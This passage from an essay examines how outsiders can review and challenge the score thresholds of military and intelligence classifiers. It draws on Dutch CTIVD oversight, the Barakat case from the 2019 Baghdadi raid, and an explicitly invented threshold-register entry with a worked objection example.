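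Allied forces can refuse to take part. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian officers at the coalition's air headquarters held a "red card" that let them keep Australian aircraft off a target, although the coalition could then send another country's aircraft. An ally has more influence over a threshold if the partner wants its data. Dutch intelligence services must justify cooperation with a foreign service in a written "weighing note" before it begins, and they amended 24 of these notes after their oversight committee found unlawful elements in them. Such a note could make data sharing conditional on the partner disclosing its error rates, although there is no public sign that one ever has.

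### Inspectors general and legislatures

An inspector general can demand documents from people who would ignore an analyst's request. The Pentagon's office has already looked at Project Maven, but its January 2022 report examined how officials managed the contracts. The office can recommend a new threshold but can't impose one. The defense secretary may stop an inquiry that touches on intelligence or sensitive operational plans, if he tells Congress why. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

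Legislatures can change the law and withhold money, but they mostly react to cases and rarely know that a particular setting exists. The Dutch parliament can ask the oversight committee to investigate a matter. In 2025 the oversight committee completed one such inquiry for parliament's intelligence committee and gave it the findings in secret. Members of the intelligence committee may therefore learn why a service acted as it did, but they can't explain it to voters.

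### An overseer with access to the systems

The best-documented outside examination of an intelligence agency's algorithms comes from that Dutch committee, the CTIVD, which oversees the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the CTIVD has direct access to all relevant information and systems at both services. Their staff must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can bring in experts.

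The Dutch oversight committee, CTIVD, had trouble examining the intelligence services' automated analysis, which ranges from simple searches to profiling people. Since 2018, Dutch law has required the services to keep checking their models and algorithms, from development through to use. CTIVD's *Progress Report II* (2019), a baseline measurement, found no uniform checks on how the techniques worked and high risks of unlawful conduct in all areas. *Voortgangsrapportage IV* (2020), its fourth progress report, concluded that outsiders still could not verify the process because the services mostly lacked effective internal controls and uniform procedures. It nevertheless lowered the risk rating from high to medium because the services had adopted policies and put project leaders in charge.

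Missing records were a bigger obstacle for this committee than secrecy. Even an overseer with access to every file can't assess why someone chose a threshold of 0.80 if nobody wrote down the reason.

The committee has since moved closer to examining settings. It had already written in 2020 that the lawful interception of bulk communications depends on constantly turning the right knobs to the right position. In September 2025 it announced an exploratory inquiry into the services' use of AI, and in December an inquiry covering how they filter intercepted data. By August 2026 it had reported on the filters, as AIVD's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie op CTIVD-rapport nr. 85 over de toepassing van het filterkader* (2026) shows. The filter inquiry is probably the closest public precedent for an outside body examining an intelligence filter instead of its individual results.

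Changing a setting is harder than examining it. In 2026 the committee found that too many people had access to the services' bulk datasets and that the services kept data too long, according to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The group counted thirteen recommendations and pointed out that the problem was not new. In their reply, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the Dutch ministers accepted most of the recommendations wholly or partly but rejected one, a framework for assessing the datasets in combination.

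A disagreement can also last a long time. In December 2023 the committee told the services that some of their cybersecurity partnerships with companies had no legal basis. The ministers disagreed, and in 2025 the services were still drafting rules. The committee does have binding powers over a few matters under a temporary law, including how long the services may keep bulk datasets, and the government can appeal to the Council of State, a high administrative court. Some members of the Tweede Kamer (2026) welcomed the effect of that appeal.

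The committee judges whether the services act lawfully, and others judge whether they are effective. Because the services have a legal duty to check their algorithms, an untested threshold is a legal matter. A threshold that has been tested but rests on a questionable cost ratio might be outside the committee's remit. Air strikes by the armed forces are also outside it.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who believe an intelligence agency has acted unlawfully against them, even if they have no proof. It can examine secret files, decide legal questions on assumed facts, issue orders and award compensation. If it rules against a complainant, it usually doesn't tell them whether the agency was watching them. No comparable tribunal seems to exist for people injured in air strikes.

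### What Barakat could find out

The case of Barakat Ahmad Barakat, the Syrian who lost an arm in the 2019 Baghdadi raid, shows how little an injured person can learn, even with help from a national broadcaster's lawyers. NPR sued the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a redacted copy of its June 2020 assessment. Most of the answers below come from NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), and those about the software and the second review come from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026).

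| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Why did US forces consider the van hostile? | It kept going after warning shots. These landed 15 to 20 metres ahead of it, which gave the driver two or three seconds at 15 miles per hour |
| Did anyone fire from the van? | No, according to an official's email from 2020 |
| Did it carry explosives? | A pilot thought so, but reviewers could not establish what had exploded |
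| What showed that the men were fighters? | An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on this, if the intelligence supported it. Central Command found no record of one |
| Did software detect the van? | Reportedly yes, according to Katrina Manson's book of 2026 |
| What were the score, the threshold and the model version? | Nothing |
| What did a second review conclude? | The Pentagon never released the result |

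For more than six years, Barakat didn't know that software had played a part, so he had no reason to ask about a threshold. He also had no effective way to get an answer. The Pentagon apparently never contacted him before it rejected his account. The Zomia Center, which helps civilian victims of military strikes, asked for a new review in 2022 and heard nothing until NPR inquired the next year.

The reviewers also set a standard of evidence that few people fleeing a burning van could meet. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, reports that they held the lack of metadata in photographs of the van against the claim. Metadata is the hidden record of when and where someone took a picture, and most social media companies remove it automatically. Airwars had not found a metadata requirement in 93 earlier requests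 for information from the military or in 1,300 earlier assessments.

Knowing the threshold might not have helped Barakat much, since his stronger complaint is about what the troops concluded from a van driving towards them. But a faint detection just above the threshold would raise a different question from a clear one, and only someone with access to the records can tell whether the detection was faint or clear. In response to NPR's findings, members of Congress introduced a bill to re-examine cases of civilian harm since 2011, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

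### An entry in a threshold register

A *threshold register* would record each setting in a form that people other than its owner can use. This invented entry covers the vehicle classifier on the road:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | Flag vehicles that score 0.80 or more |
| Owner | The commander of the unit that watches the road, by name |
| Reason | One missed launcher is as bad as ten false flags. A flag only sends an analyst to the video, and a strike needs a second source |
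| Test result | Ten days of local video with 10,000 vehicles, including 200 launchers: 160 launchers found, 40 missed, 480 false flags |
| Conditions of validity | Model version 3.2; launchers make up 1% to 3% of traffic; analysts have at least two minutes per flag |
| Dissent | A night-shift analyst thinks the model overreacts to covered lorries. Owner: too few images to test this yet |
| Expiry | 31 January, or as soon as a condition fails. Until the owner renews the entry, no flag may support a target nomination |
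| Objections | The owner answers within seven days. The next higher commander hears appeals, also within seven days |

Suppose that the harvest then brings 200 covered grain lorries a day onto the road, and the software flags 30 of them. An objection might proceed like this:

1. The analyst reports that she now gets 94 flags a day instead of 64. She still has only 128 minutes to check them, or 82 seconds each, so one of the conditions has failed. She doesn't have to show that 0.80 is wrong.
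2. The entry lapses. Analysts go on watching the video, but no flag can support a nomination until the owner replies.
3. Testers look for the cause. Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, describe how a heatmap of an ambiguous image could reveal that a model had taken a fishing boat's harpoon as a sign of a military vessel. Here a heatmap shows that the model reacts to tarpaulins.
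4. The testers recalculate the weighted errors. At 0.80 there are now 78 false flags and four misses, which gives 78 + 4 × 10 = 118. At 0.90, where the software would still flag five of the lorries, the total is 15 + 10 × 10 = 115. Before the harvest the totals were 88 and 110.
5. The owner keeps 0.80, because a difference of three is too small to matter and the harvest will end in three weeks. He adds an hour of analyst time a day, sends images of the lorries to the developers and shortens the entry's expiry date to three weeks.
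6. The analyst still prefers 0.90. The owner records her dissent, and she can appeal.

She didn't get the threshold changed, but she got more time to check each flag and an answer she can dispute. Because the owner recorded his cost ratio, other people can challenge it too. If a specialist in civilian harm persuades the higher commander that a missed launcher is only as bad as six false flags, the totals become 102 and 75, and 0.90 is clearly the better threshold.

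A register only helps if people fill it in. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of 433 AI systems reported by government organisations were in the country's public algorithm register, according to DataGuidance. Not every system had to be registered, but the low share is still a cause for concern. An armed force could configure its software to reject any threshold without a valid register entry number, though an officer in a hurry might then give "operational necessity" as the reason for every threshold.

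### Secrecy and enemy adaptation

Secrecy is most justified for simple filters, such as a radar's minimum speed. A classifier's threshold of 0.80 is less useful to an enemy who can't run the model, because he doesn't know what score his truck would get. But if he has stolen a copy, he can try disguises until the score falls below 0.80. A military could reasonably keep both values secret but publish that the thresholds exist, which office owns them, when they expire and how many objections are pending.

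Reviewers with security clearance can examine information that can't be made public. The Dutch committee shows that outsiders can inspect secret systems and publish much of what they find, so the need to keep information from the public doesn't justify keeping it from all outsiders. However, reviewers who depend on an agency for access may become too sympathetic to it, and the public can't easily check their judgement. No such body appears to have publicly reviewed the thresholds of a wartime targeting system.

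An enemy might invent civilian deaths to get a threshold raised, just as it might stage an incident to force a pause. An outside complaint should therefore lead to a test, and only its result should affect the threshold.

### Speed

People can challenge a threshold between strikes, because it is in place before a target appears and will affect the next one as well. A seven-day objection therefore doesn't need to fit between a detection in Maven and a strike ordered from the same screen, where there would be no time for it.

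Sometimes a threshold has to change immediately. The Dutch temporary law offers a partial model for reviewing urgent changes afterwards. It lets the services add a target's new phone number or similar identifier to a running operation without new permission. Since October 2025, the CTIVD has had binding oversight of these additions. Members of the Tweede Kamer were pleased that the power to add identifiers had made the services more effective.

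The comparison fails when the harm is irreversible. A service can stop an unlawful wiretap and delete the recordings, but a review the next morning can't reverse a strike. Emergency changes are therefore easier to defend if they affect only what analysts look at. If a lower threshold could lead directly to strikes, the additional cases it flags should need a second source until the change is reviewed, as after a serious incident. No public trial shows whether units would follow such a rule under fire.

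### Who answers for the result?

Some officers will object that a commander can't be responsible for a threshold that analysts, lawyers and committees have all helped to shape. If a strike goes wrong, he could point out that the red team had no objections. This is a real danger if challengers can veto a setting, but a much smaller one if they can only demand an answer, because the threshold's owner still decides on the setting and signs for it.

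A recorded objection may make a commander's responsibility clearer. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors can be responsible for their subordinates' breaches if they had information that should have warned them and did not do what they feasibly could to prevent the breaches. A commander who has read that the model mistakes grain lorries for launchers can't later claim ignorance. He therefore has reason to take the objection seriously, but also an incentive to discourage people from putting objections in writing. Letting analysts send a copy to the next higher headquarters would make written objections harder to discourage.

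Some Dutch intelligence powers already have expiry dates. In 2020, permission to identify people by analysing intercepted metadata lasted a year, and permission to select the content of intercepted communications lasted three months. Armed forces don't appear to have publicly tested expiry dates on targeting thresholds. If a setting switched off when it expired, a unit could lose its launcher detection during a rocket attack. The entry above avoids this by leaving the flags on the screen and restricting what they can lead to. Owners could still renew a threshold every few months without reviewing it, so the software should accept a renewal only with a new test result.
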